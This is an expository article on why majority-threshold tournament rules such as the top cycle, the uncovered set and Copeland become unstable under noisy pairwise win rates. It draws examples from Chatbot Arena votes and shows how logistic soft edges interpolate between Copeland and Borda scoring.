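# Majority thresholds on noisy pairwise win rates: why they make chosen winners unstable, and what continuous scoring changes

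## From pairwise win rates to a set of winners

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn many judgments into one decision. Much of it works with pairwise comparisons, such as which of two candidates more voters prefer, which of two teams wins a match, or which of two chatbots gives the better answer. The basic quantity is the win rate P(a,b), the probability that a beats b in a single comparison, with P(b,a) = 1 − P(a,b).

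Many voting rules consider only whether each win rate is above or below one half. They treat a candidate who wins 51 percent of the comparisons with an opponent the same as one who wins 95 percent, and they choose winners from the pattern of who beats whom. This approach goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century and has considerable merits, but it is sensitive to noise. Analysts usually have only estimates of the win rates, and when a rate is near one half, a tiny error in its estimate can reverse the majority and change the whole set of winners. One remedy is to replace the threshold with a score that rises continuously with the win rate, though this has drawbacks too.

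### From counts to a graph

Choosing winners starts with estimating a win rate for each pair, which is the number of comparisons one option won divided by the number of times the two met. If c beats a in 51 of 100 comparisons, the estimate of P(c,a) is 0.51. Analysts commonly leave ties out or credit half a win to each side. With 100 independent comparisons and a win rate near one half, the standard error is about 0.05, so a recorded 0.51 is consistent with a true value of 0.48.

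The third step is the majority threshold. If the estimate of P(c,a) is above one half, we record "c beats a", and if it is below one half, we record "a beats c". An estimate of exactly one half needs a tie-break. We then discard the estimates and draw an arrow from winner to loser for every pair. The resulting graph, called the majority tournament, has exactly one arrow between any two alternatives. Finally, a rule called a tournament solution takes this graph and returns a set of one or more winners.

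### Where the comparisons come from

Ranked ballots are the classic source of pairwise comparisons. A voter who ranks five candidates has compared all ten pairs, so a stack of ballots gives a count for every pair. Sports also provide comparisons, including from events with more than two competitors. *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (Alqithami, 2026) draws on PrefLib, a public library of preference data in which some of the "ballots" are rankings of Formula 1 drivers by lap time. These rankings give pairwise counts in the same way as votes do.

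The newest source of pairwise data is the comparison of AI models. The best-known collection comes from the website Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for neither, as *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) describes. Arena reports more than 82 million votes. One of its leaderboard pages plots the number of comparisons for each pair of models and the fraction of non-tied comparisons that each model won.

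*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) notes that Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a single strength and derives each win rate from the difference between two strengths. Arena does not apply a majority threshold. Anyone can build a majority tournament from the same votes, but there are few votes per pair. A public release of 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 covers 53 models, which form 1,378 pairs, so the average pair has fewer than 100 votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) kept only 23 of the models in order to have enough head-to-head votes.

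### Why majorities can form cycles

An alternative that beats every other by a majority is the Condorcet winner, and it seems an easy choice. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) gives the usual argument for picking it, which is that if any other alternative were chosen, a majority of voters would prefer the Condorcet winner and could overturn the choice.

There may be no such alternative, however. Suppose three voters rank three candidates. The first voter's order is a, b, c, the second's is b, c, a, and the third's is c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Condorcet knew of such cycles. In 1953 McGarvey proved more generally that any tournament can arise as the majority tournament of some set of ranked ballots. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*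 (Brandt, Seedig and colleagues, 2020) cites this theorem to justify studying tournaments without reference to the ballots behind them.

How often cycles occur depends heavily on the data. Large political elections almost always have a Condorcet winner. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, found none in only 1 of 364 elections in PrefLib's political data and 2 of 458 in another collection. The exceptions they display are the 2007 Glasgow City Council election in the Govan ward and the 2021 Minneapolis City Council election in Ward 2. Small polls lack a Condorcet winner much more often. There was none in 6,050 of 22,477 polls in a collection averaging 27 voters per poll, or in 205 of 974 in another averaging about nine. Some of these cases are probably due to exact ties, which are easily produced with so few voters and can also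 leave a poll without a Condorcet winner.

For AI models, the evidence on cycles is mixed. In the Chatbot Arena votes that *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) analyses, GPT-4 beat every other selected model, but the win rates as a whole did not fit a total ordering. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers of 20 models in pairs. Its preferences among three models far apart in quality were inconsistent on 4 percent of instructions, compared with 8 percent for three closely matched models. Each figure comes from a single trio, so the direction matters more than the exact values. When the researchers averaged over all instructions and showed each pair of answers in both orders, no cycles remained among the models. A few cycles came back when they showed each pair only once, with the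 answers in random order, so at least some cycles result from crude measurement.

Quality metrics can also be treated as voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) took results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and compared models in pairs by majority vote among three metrics, such as accuracy, running time and output length. Majority cycles appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. The criterion for counting a subject was easy to meet, because any of the 20 possible trios of metrics only had to produce one cycle among any three models. There is also no reason to expect metrics as different as speed and accuracy to rank the same models highly.

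### Five measures on one tournament

A Condorcet winner may not exist, so theorists have devised many ways to choose winners from a tournament that lacks one. The table gives an invented example with four alternatives to show how the main methods work. Each pair has met 100 times, and each entry is the row's win rate against the column.

| | a | b | c | d | Copeland score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
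| a | – | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.597 |
| b | 0.40 | – | 0.65 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.533 |
| c | 0.51 | 0.35 | – | 0.40 | 1 | 0.420 |
| d | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | – | 1 | 0.450 |

The majority threshold turns these numbers into six arrows: a beats b and d, b beats c and d, c beats a, and d beats c. There is no Condorcet winner, because one would need three wins and none of the four has more than two.

The Copeland score is the number of opponents an alternative beats by a majority. Picking the alternative with the highest score gives a tie between a and b.

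The top cycle, also called the Smith set, contains every alternative that can reach all the others along a chain of majority wins. Equivalently, it is the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. Here a beats b and d and reaches c through b. Next, b beats c and d and reaches a through c. Alternative c beats a and reaches b and d through a. Alternative d beats only c, but it reaches a through c and then b through a. All four alternatives therefore belong to the top cycle, so it doesn't narrow the field in this example.

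The uncovered set is stricter. One alternative covers another if it beats that alternative and also beats everything that alternative beats. In the example b covers d, because b beats d and also beats c, which is all that d can beat. The other three survive:

- Only c beats a, and c does not beat b, which a does.
- Only a beats b, and a does not beat c, which b does.
- Both b and d beat c, but neither of them beats a, which c does.

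The uncovered set is therefore a, b and c. An alternative is uncovered exactly when it can reach every other one in at most two steps, and d is excluded because the shortest path from d to b has three.

The Borda score ignores the arrows and averages an alternative's win rates against all its opponents. For a this is (0.60 + 0.49 + 0.70)/3, or 0.597. (Borda's original method awards points for each position on a ballot, but with complete rankings it puts the candidates in the same order.) Arena also plots this average for its models. The Borda score ranks c last, below d, even though c is in the uncovered set and d is not. The tournament counts c's 51 to 49 win over a as a full win, but in the average it adds barely more than a narrow loss would.

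When a Condorcet winner does exist, the top cycle and the uncovered set contain only that alternative, and it alone has the highest Copeland score. It may not have the highest Borda score, however. Suppose three of five voters rank a first, b second and c third, and the other two rank b first, c second and a third. Then a beats both rivals by three votes to two and has a Borda score of 0.6, but b scores 0.7 because every voter prefers it to c.

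### Direction and size

Peter Fishburn sorted voting rules by the information they need in a 1977 paper, *Condorcet social choice functions*. His class C1 consists of the rules that need only the direction of each majority, which means the majority tournament and nothing else. C2 rules need its size as well. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) gives the two classes more descriptive names, tournament rules and weighted-tournament rules. Copeland's rule, the top cycle and the uncovered set belong to C1, and Borda's rule to C2. Everything else falls into a third class, C3. Plurality voting is there, since it depends on how many voters put a candidate first, and as Ding and colleagues point out, no list of head-to-head margins contains that information. (They also follow the common habit of counting C1 rules as a special case of C2, where Fishburn kept the classes apart.)

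Election scholars usually state the margin of a majority as a difference in votes. For noisy win rates, it is more convenient to define the margin as the win rate's distance from one half. A result of 60 to 40 in 100 comparisons is a margin of 20 votes by the first definition and 0.10 by the second.

C1 rules ignore the size of each majority. If b's record against c in the example improves from 65 wins in 100 to 90, no arrow changes direction, so every C1 rule returns the same winners. But b's Borda score rises to 0.617 and overtakes a's.

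Fishburn had ranked ballots in mind, but C1 and C2 rules need only a table of win rates, so they work just as well where no ballots exist. Plurality voting does not, because it needs each voter's first choice among all 53 models, and an Arena visitor only compares two answers.

### Two meanings of stability

"Stability" has two meanings in this field. For noisy win rates, it means that small changes in the win rates cause only small changes in the output. In tournament theory, it concerns changes to the list of alternatives, not to the win rates. Brandt and colleagues call a rule stable if its choice stays the same when unchosen alternatives leave or join the list. Formally, let S(B) be the set that the rule chooses from a list B. The rule is stable if, for any two lists B and C and any set X contained in both, S(B) and S(C) both equal X exactly when S(B ∪ C) equals X.

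Copeland's rule fails this test on the four-alternative example. It chooses a and b from the full list, but if the losers c and d drop out, a beats b and wins alone. Borda's rule also fails. It picks a from the full list, but if the losers b and d drop out, c beats a by 51 to 49. The Borda score handles noise very well, however, since one more win for c over a lowers a's score by only a third of a percentage point. The top cycle passes the tournament theorists' test on every tournament but is sensitive to noise. In this example it contains all four alternatives, but if two of the hundred comparisons between a and c had gone the other way, it would have contained only a.

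## How a small error in one win rate changes the winners

The majority threshold is constant except at one half, where it jumps. Correcting a win rate from 0.55 to 0.95 leaves the majority tournament unchanged, but correcting one from 0.499 to 0.501 reverses an arrow. If we write the arrow as 0 or 1, the threshold magnifies that difference of 0.002 to 1, a factor of 500. For a difference of 0.0002 across one half, the factor is 5,000, and it grows without limit as the difference shrinks. The threshold therefore has no Lipschitz constant, which is a finite limit on how much a function can magnify a change in its input.

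A tournament solution's winners can change only when a win rate crosses one half. The effect depends on which pairwise result this reverses.

### One arrow among ten alternatives

In an example with ten alternatives, numbered 1 to 10, the lower-numbered alternative in each pair wins with probability 0.7, except that 1 beats 10 with probability only 0.501. The estimate for that one pair is 0.002 too low, at 0.499, while the other 44 estimates are exact.

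| | P(1,10) = 0.501 | P(1,10) = 0.499 |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | 1 | all ten |
| Uncovered set | 1 | 1, 2 and 10 |
| Highest Copeland score | 1 (nine wins) | 1 and 2 (eight wins each) |
| Highest Borda score | 1 (0.6779) | 1 (0.6777) |

After the reversal, alternative 10 beats 1, which beats everything from 2 to 9, and each of those beats 10. A chain of wins now leads from any alternative to any other, so the top cycle grows from one member to all ten, including 9, which loses to eight of its nine opponents.

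The uncovered set grows less, adding only alternatives 10 and 2. Alternative 10 now beats 1, which beats all the rest, so 10 reaches every alternative in at most two steps. Alternative 2 reaches 1 through 10 and beats the rest directly. The remaining alternatives stay out because 2 beats each of them and everything they beat. On the Copeland score, 1 drops from nine wins to eight and ties with 2. The Borda score of 1 falls by only 0.002/9, so its lead over 2 hardly changes.

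The example depends on an unusual set of win rates, because under a Bradley–Terry model the strongest alternative would have its largest margin against the weakest. Real contests do not always follow that pattern. Saile and Suksompong (2018), in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, mention "bogey teams", weak sides that often beat certain stronger ones. Still, most narrow margins are probably between alternatives of similar strength, where a reversal usually has less effect on the winners.

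Of the 45 arrows, 36 do not involve alternative 1, and if any one of these is reversed, 1 still beats everything and remains the only winner. If the arrow between 1 and some alternative k from 3 to 10 is reversed instead, the top cycle consists of alternatives 1 to k, and the uncovered set consists of 1, 2 and k. A near-tie between first and third place can therefore expand the top cycle to three members at most.

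The remaining arrow, between 1 and 2, is the ordinary case of two near-tied leaders. If P(1,2) falls from 0.501 to 0.499, alternative 2 beats everything, and all three tournament rules replace 1 with 2, so the old and new sets of winners have no member in common. This is often harmless, because two alternatives that split their meetings evenly may be about equally good. Any method that names a single winner also has to switch somewhere, and Borda's method switches when two Borda scores cross.

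Two alternatives can be evenly matched against each other and still have very different records against the others. Suppose alternative 1 wins 55 percent of its comparisons with each of the other eight, and alternative 2 wins 90 percent. Their Borda scores are about 0.54 and 0.86. The tournament rules choose alternative 1 if it wins 501 of its 1,000 comparisons with alternative 2, but choose alternative 2 if alternative 1 wins only 499.

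### How many arrows have to turn

*Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2019) measures how close each alternative is to entering or leaving the winning set. A winner's margin of victory is the smallest number of arrows that must be reversed to remove it from the set. A non-winner's margin is the smallest number that must be reversed to add it, written as a negative number. A winner with a margin of 3 stays in the set after any two reversals, and a non-winner with a margin of −1 can enter it after a single reversal.

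In a tournament with n alternatives, ⌊n/2⌋ reversals (half of n, rounded down) are always enough to remove a given winner x from the top cycle, the uncovered set or the set of Copeland winners. Leaving out x, the alternative with the most wins beats at least half of its rivals. With ten alternatives, it beats at least four of eight, so reversing its losses to the others (at most four) and any loss to x makes it a Condorcet winner. All three rules then choose it alone. Some tournaments require the full ⌊n/2⌋ reversals.

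Getting a non-winner in is a different matter, and the rules vary widely:

- For the top cycle, one reversal is always enough. Give the outsider a win over an alternative that is uncovered among the rest, and it can reach everything in at most three steps.
- For the uncovered set, the number is at most log₂ n, rounded up, which is four for ten alternatives. The outsider needs wins over a few helpers that between them beat everything else. Some alternative always beats at least half of those not yet reached, so each new helper roughly halves the remainder.
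- For Copeland's rule, it can take n − 2 reversals. An alternative with no wins trails an unbeaten leader by n − 1. Each reversal closes the gap by one, except that the arrow between the two of them closes it by two.

In the ten-alternative example, before the error, alternative 10 is one reversal away from the top cycle and the uncovered set but eight away from the highest Copeland score. Reversing the arrow between 1 and 10 also brings alternatives 2 to 9 into the top cycle, although none of them is part of that comparison. Brill and colleagues point out that this can happen with the uncovered set too. An analyst therefore can't judge how safe an alternative's position is from its own results alone.

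The margin of victory counts how many arrows must reverse, but not how easily each one reverses. Alternative 1 has a margin of victory of one, because 2 would replace it if the arrow between them reversed. With P(1,2) at 0.70, noise will rarely reverse that arrow. At 0.501, noise would reverse it nearly half the time unless the sample was huge, yet the margin of victory would still be one. Brill and colleagues also define a weighted version, in which each arrow has its own weight. If that weight is the distance of the arrow's win rate from 0.5, the measure becomes the total amount by which win rates must move. Removing 1 from the top cycle then requires a change of 0.20, and adding any of the other nine requires a change of 0.001. The weighted version can be much harder to compute. For alternatives outside the uncovered set, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

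### Distance in win rates

A second approach is to ask how far the win rates can move before the result changes. Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* for a network of computers with no central server. Each computer starts with one ranking and repeatedly averages its estimates of the win rates with a neighbour's, so the estimates gradually approach the true averages for the whole network. The researchers wanted to know when the estimates are close enough to give the right final ranking.

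Their stability radius is the largest distance r such that every set of inputs within r of the true one gives the same ranking. They measure distance in the usual geometric way, as the square root of the summed squares of the separate errors. For a ranking by Copeland score, they find that the radius is the smallest margin of any pair:

r = min |P(a,b) − 1/2|, taken over all pairs a, b.

The paper derives this formula for win rates that satisfy a strict form of transitivity, so that the majorities form a clear order. The formula is best treated as a safe distance, because no majority reverses if every error is smaller than the smallest margin, with or without transitivity. Whether the ranking changes just beyond that distance depends on the pair with the smallest margin. If the two are neighbours in the order, they swap places. In the ten-alternative example, the radius is 0.001, and crossing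 it produces two ties, between 1 and 2 and between 9 and 10. A rule that breaks ties by number would restore the old order.

The radius can also be too conservative when there are many small errors. If all 45 estimates in the example were off by 0.0009, no majority would change, although the combined distance would be about 0.006.

The Borda order is much less sensitive to such errors here. Changing the order of the ten alternatives by moving a single win rate requires a shift of about 0.10, roughly a hundred times the smallest margin. The smallest such shift lowers P(1,2) from 0.70 to just under 0.60, which brings the two leaders level. Le Caillec and colleagues also give a Borda radius, equal to the smallest gap between two scores divided by √2, but they measure it in scores, not win rates, so the two formulas are not directly comparable.

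Copeland's rule can do well when no margin is small. In one of their simulations, 3,000 computers held rankings of seven alternatives drawn from a Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor with every pair it places in the wrong order. They replaced between 1 and 45 percent of the rankings with the exact reverse of the true order. Early in the averaging, Copeland's rule failed with fewer reversed rankings than Borda's did, but later it made smaller errors in the ranking. With the factor they chose, 0.6, the higher of two neighbours in the true order has a win rate of 1/1.6, or 0.625, so every margin is at least 0.125 before any rankings are replaced. The simulation provides little evidence about near-ties, because about a fifth of the rankings would have to be reversed before the expected majority between two neighbours changed.

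Le Caillec and colleagues also show that the stability radius changes no faster than its inputs. An analyst with accurate estimates can therefore tell how close the ranking is to changing, even though the change may be abrupt.

(In the study of elections, "margin of victory" usually means the smallest number of votes whose change alters the winner. It lies somewhere between the two measures above, since it counts votes and a narrow majority takes few of them to overturn.)

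### How often noise reverses a majority

After m independent comparisons, an estimated win rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.5/√m. A reversal occurs when the error exceeds the margin Δ in the wrong direction. The normal approximation gives this a probability of Φ(−2Δ√m), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a true win rate of 0.51 (Δ = 0.01) and 100 comparisons, 2Δ√m is 0.2, so the probability of a reversal is 42 percent.

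| True win rate | 100 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 49% | 47% | 42% |
| 0.51 | 42% | 26% | 2% |
| 0.55 | 16% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

These figures count half of all exact 50–50 results as errors, which noticeably affects only the first column. In the ten-alternative example, the pair with a true rate of 0.501 would still come out wrong 42 percent of the time after 10,000 comparisons. Reducing that to 2 percent takes about a million comparisons.

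A tournament also has many pairs, and each can produce an error. If just 100 of the 1,378 pairs in Arena's 2025 release had a true win rate of 0.51 and 100 votes each, the majority would pick the wrong winner in about 42 of them. If ten alternatives have a strict order, and the better one in each pair has a true win rate of 0.51, then with 1,000 separate comparisons per pair, the true leader keeps all nine of its wins only about 6 percent of the time.

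Saile and Suksompong studied how independent errors affect the winners when there are many alternatives. In their model, the result of each pairwise comparison is random, and each side has at least probability p of winning, though the exact probabilities can differ from pair to pair. If p shrinks more slowly than 1/n as the number of alternatives n grows, the top cycle almost surely contains every alternative. Their proof shows that with 1,000 alternatives and p at 2 percent, the chance that the top cycle leaves any out is below 1.5 percent. The uncovered set needs more noise to include every alternative, with p shrinking more slowly than √(log n / n). Both thresholds are tight, so neither result holds in general with substantially less noise.

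Saile and Suksompong's condition is demanding because it applies to every pair, including the strongest alternative against the weakest. With a true win rate of 0.70 and 100 comparisons, the chance of a reversal is far below 2 percent. They also cite earlier simulations by Brandt and Seedig, in which most tournament solutions were much more selective on realistic preferences than on random arrows. Saile and Suksompong's result is most relevant to large fields with few comparisons per pair. Independence is a reasonable assumption when each comparison involves only two alternatives, but less reasonable for ranked ballots, where a single voter affects every pair.

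### The number of comparisons needed

Two standard inequalities give a number of comparisons that is enough to guarantee that the whole tournament is right. One is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance of a large error in an average. For m independent comparisons, an estimated win rate differs from the true one by Δ or more, in either direction, with probability at most 2·exp(−2mΔ²). A majority can be wrong only if this error is at least as large as the pair's margin.

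The union bound then covers all the pairs together. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if Δ is the smallest margin and each pair has m comparisons,

Pr(at least one majority is wrong) ≤ n(n − 1)·exp(−2mΔ²).

Alqithami states this bound and notes that whenever every majority is right, the top cycle and the uncovered set are right as well. To be 95 percent sure, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for m:

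m = ln(n(n − 1)/0.05) / (2Δ²).

For ten alternatives, the logarithm is ln 1,800, or about 7.5. A smallest margin of 0.01 therefore requires 7.5/0.0002, or about 37,500 comparisons per pair, which is about 1.7 million for all 45 pairs. A smallest margin of 0.05 requires about 1,500 comparisons per pair, and a smallest margin of 0.001, as in the ten-alternative example, requires about 3.75 million per pair.

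The margin therefore matters far more than the number of alternatives. Halving the margin quadruples the number of comparisons per pair, while going from ten alternatives to a hundred raises it only from 37,500 to about 61,000. (The number of pairs grows too, of course, from 45 to 4,950.)

The formula is cautious because it treats every pair as if it had the smallest margin. Alqithami also gives a version in which each pair has its own margin and its own number of comparisons. Suppose one pair has a margin of 0.01 and the other 44 have margins of 0.20. Then 22,000 comparisons for the close pair and 105 for each of the others are enough, about 27,000 in all instead of 1.7 million. But this requires knowing beforehand which pair is close, because the bound assumes that the numbers of comparisons are fixed in advance.

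Small margins are hard to avoid when there are many candidates. If the win rates of Arena's 1,378 pairs were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, the smallest margin would be about 0.0002. The formula would then require more than 100 million comparisons of every pair, which is more than all the votes Arena reports. Real win rates are not spread so evenly, but with this many pairs, some are bound to be very close to one half, so nobody can expect to recover every majority. Many of these majorities don't affect the winners, though, and scores that vary continuously don't need a minimum margin to be stable.

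When two options are exactly tied, more comparisons can't settle which one beats the other. The estimated win rate is as likely to land above one half as below it at any sample size, so two analysts with separate data will disagree about the direction half the time. Neither direction is correct, because the true win rate is one half.

Majority thresholds use data efficiently when every margin stays above a fixed minimum. Procaccia, Shah and a colleague studied how many votes a rule needs to recover the true ranking in a Mallows model. For rules that follow the pairwise majorities, the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, and no rule can do better in the long run. Some other rules, such as plurality, need many more votes. This agrees with the formula above, because a Mallows model with a fixed factor keeps every margin above a fixed minimum, so only the logarithmic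 term grows.

### Noise sensitivity

Mathematicians have also studied errors in individual votes, under the name noise sensitivity. *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games* (Kalai, 2018) describes the model that Kalai, Itai Benjamini and Oded Schramm introduced in 1999 to study how often such errors change the result of an election. In the model, each voter chooses between two candidates by a fair coin toss, and the officials then miscount each vote with a small probability t.

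A voting rule is noise stable if this probability is small whenever t is small, regardless of the number of voters. It is noise sensitive if, for every fixed t above zero, the probability approaches one half as the number of voters grows. With many voters, the announced result of a noise-sensitive rule is almost useless as evidence of the true result, even if only one vote in a thousand is wrong.

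Simple majority is noise stable. In a large electorate, the probability of a changed result tends to arccos(1 − 2t)/π, which is 6.4 percent when officials miscount 1 percent of the votes. Elchanan Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz later proved that no rule does better in the limit, if each voter's influence becomes negligible as the electorate grows. (A dictatorship does do better. Its result changes only when the officials miscount the dictator's own vote, which happens 1 percent of the time.)

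Taking majorities of majorities can amplify small errors. In one such scheme, voters are divided into groups of three and each group's majority becomes a single vote. Those votes are then grouped in threes, and so on until one winner remains. A small error rate grows by a factor of nearly 1.5 at each level, because each level applies another threshold to the output of the one below. With ten levels, which means 59,049 voters, miscounting 1 percent of the votes changes the result about 26 percent of the time. With more levels, that figure approaches 50 percent.

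*Noise sensitivity and chaos in social choice theory* (Kalai, 2010) connects this to elections with more than two candidates. Each voter ranks the candidates at random, and a two-candidate rule decides each pair. Kalai proved that if the rule is noise sensitive, all patterns of pairwise results become equally likely as the electorate grows, which is called social chaos. The converse is also true. With three candidates, two of the eight patterns are cycles, so under social chaos the chance of a cycle approaches one in four.

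*Noise sensitivity and Social Chaos* (Gubinelli, 2011) gives a short proof based on an exact equation. The probability of a cycle among three candidates is (3N − 1)/2, where N is the probability that the result between two candidates changes when officials miscount each vote with probability one third. One third is the probability that a random voter ranks candidate a between b and c, and so prefers a to only one of them. For simple majority, N is about 0.392, which gives a cycle probability of 8.8 percent. For a noise-sensitive rule, N approaches one half and the cycle probability approaches 25 percent.

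These results are consistent with the fragility of the majority threshold, because noise stability is an average over all possible electorates, and most of them are not close. Among M voters who toss coins, the winner's lead is typically about √M votes, and miscounts typically shift it by about 2√(tM). At t = 0.01 the shift is a fifth of the lead, so most results survive. But the same miscounts can easily change the winner when an electorate is nearly tied. Kalai also concedes that voters who toss coins are far from realistic.

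Hązła, Mossel and Ross (2018) studied those close cases in *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections*. Voters still rank the candidates at random and a simple majority still decides each pair, but every pair is nearly tied, with a lead much smaller than the square root of the number of voters. In the limit of many voters, every possible set of pairwise winners is equally likely, so the probability that one of k candidates beats all the others (a Condorcet winner) tends to k/2^(k−1). For three candidates that is 75 percent, compared with 91.2 percent when the elections need not be close. For ten it is about 2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent.

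Majority rule, the most stable rule for two candidates, produces chaos among several when all the margins are small enough. Brill and colleagues note that in large fields, a tournament drawn at random in this way almost always has every alternative in both its top cycle and its uncovered set.

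## Replacing the threshold with a continuous score

The value of an arrow can rise gradually from 0 to 1 with the win rate, instead of jumping at one half. A win rate of 0.51 then counts as slightly more than half a win, and one of 0.95 as nearly a whole win.

### The soft edge

Alqithami builds such an arrow from the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. The soft edge from a to b is

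D(a,b) = σ((P(a,b) − 1/2)/τ),

where τ, the smoothing level, is a positive number. The two soft edges of a pair add up to 1, just as the two win rates do.

| Win rate | Majority threshold | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
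| 0.95 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

When τ is small, the curve is steep and resembles the threshold. It flattens as τ grows, and at τ = 1 even an alternative that wins every comparison gets a soft edge of only 0.62.

An error in a win rate can move the soft edge by at most the size of the error times the steepest slope of this curve. The slope of the logistic function at z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The two factors add up to 1, so their product is at most 1/4, which it reaches at z = 0. Dividing the margin by τ makes the curve 1/τ times as steep, so the slope of the soft edge is at most 1/(4τ). An error of e can therefore move the soft edge by at most e/(4τ), which makes 1/(4τ) the soft edge's Lipschitz constant.

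At τ = 0.05, this constant is 5. If a win rate drops from 0.51 to 0.49, the hard edge falls from 1 to 0, while the soft edge falls from about 0.55 to 0.45, just within the limit of 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. The effect on the soft edge is much smaller when the win rate is far from one half. A drop from 0.71 to 0.69 lowers it by only 0.007.

Other curves, such as a straight ramp, would work, but no curve can both rise gently and closely approximate the threshold. At τ = 0.05, the logistic curve rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between win rates of about 0.39 and 0.61. Any curve that rises that much over the same range must have a slope of at least 3.6 somewhere.

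An exact tie gives a soft edge of one half at every smoothing level. Alqithami also assigns a win rate of one half to pairs that have never met. This choice is neutral, but it gives an untested pair the same soft edge as a pair that has split 10,000 comparisons evenly. One variant accounts for sample size by multiplying the soft edge by m/(m + 5), where m is the number of comparisons that produced a winner. When m is 5, this halves the edge. The 5 is a rule of thumb. As a side effect of the factor, the winner's edge no longer approaches 1 as τ shrinks.

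The basic soft edge is not the probability that a is truly the majority winner, because that probability depends on the amount of data. If a has won 51 percent of its comparisons with b, and we assume little prior knowledge of the win rate, the probability is about 58 percent after 100 comparisons and 98 percent after 10,000. At τ = 0.05, the soft edge is 0.55 in both cases.

### A soft Copeland score

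The soft version of the Copeland score is the average of an alternative's soft edges:

C(a) = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ D(a,b), summed over all opponents b.

If every win rate is off by at most e, every soft edge is off by at most e/(4τ), and so is the score, because it is their average. If only one win rate is wrong, the score is off by at most e/(4τ(n − 1)), because the other soft edges stay the same.

The ordinary Copeland score changes in much larger steps. Le Caillec and colleagues write it as a sum of signs, +1 for each win rate above one half and −1 for each below. Reversing one pairwise result raises one alternative's score by 2 and lowers another's by 2. They show that the smallest gap between any two scores is never more than 2, so a single reversal can easily move one alternative ahead of another.

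In the ten-alternative example, the error of 0.002 in P(1,10) made alternative 1 lose a whole win. At τ = 0.05, the same error lowers alternative 1's soft Copeland score from 0.929 to 0.928, while alternative 2 stays at 0.875.

### From Copeland to Borda

The smoothing level also determines which voting rule the score resembles. In the earlier example with two evenly matched leaders, alternative 1 beats alternative 2 with P(1,2) = 0.501. But alternative 1 has a win rate of 0.55 against each of the other eight, while alternative 2 has a win rate of 0.90. The last column below gives the amount by which alternative 1's score falls, and alternative 2's rises, if P(1,2) drops to 0.499.

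| Smoothing level | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.111 |
| 0.001 | 0.970 | 0.919 | 0.051 |
| 0.005 | 0.950 | 0.939 | 0.011 |
| 0.05 | 0.706 | 0.944 | 0.001 |
| 0.20 | 0.555 | 0.838 | 0.0003 |

The soft score puts alternative 1 first, as Copeland's rule does, only when τ is below about 0.01. Above that, it puts alternative 2 first, as Borda's rule does, because the many 55 percent wins count for noticeably less than the 90 percent wins. At τ = 0.005 the change is only 0.011, but it still puts alternative 2 ahead.

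As τ approaches zero, each soft edge approaches 1 or 0, unless the pair is exactly tied. The soft score therefore approaches the share of opponents beaten, and once τ is small enough, it ranks alternatives with different numbers of wins in the same order as Copeland's method. Alternatives with equal wins can still have slightly different soft scores. In the four-alternative example, a and b have two wins each, but at τ = 0.01 their scores are 0.756 and 0.664, mainly because a's 49 to 51 loss to c still counts as 0.27 of a win.

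Exactly tied pairs keep a soft edge of one half, so in the limit each side gets half a point, as in a common form of Copeland's rule. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) defines a family of Copeland rules in which a tie is worth α points, for any α from 0 to 1, and calls the α = 0.5 rule simply "Copeland".

At the other extreme, a large τ makes (P − 1/2)/τ small, and near zero the logistic curve is almost a straight line: σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. Averaging over opponents gives

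C(a) ≈ 1/2 + (B(a) − 1/2)/(4τ),

where B(a) is the Borda score. All the soft scores crowd towards one half as τ grows, so the limit is visible only after rescaling. The rescaled score 1/2 + 4τ(C(a) − 1/2) differs from the Borda score by at most 1/(96τ²), which is about 0.01 at τ = 1. Once τ is large enough, alternatives with different Borda scores therefore stand in Borda's order. In the four-alternative example at τ = 1, the raw scores lie between 0.480 and 0.524, but a's rescaled score is 0.596, against a Borda score of 0.597.

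Rescaling the scores multiplies their errors by the same factor. Multiplying the bound e/(4τ) by 4τ gives e, the bound for the Borda score. A large τ therefore doesn't make the ranking more stable than Borda's, even though noise barely changes the raw scores.

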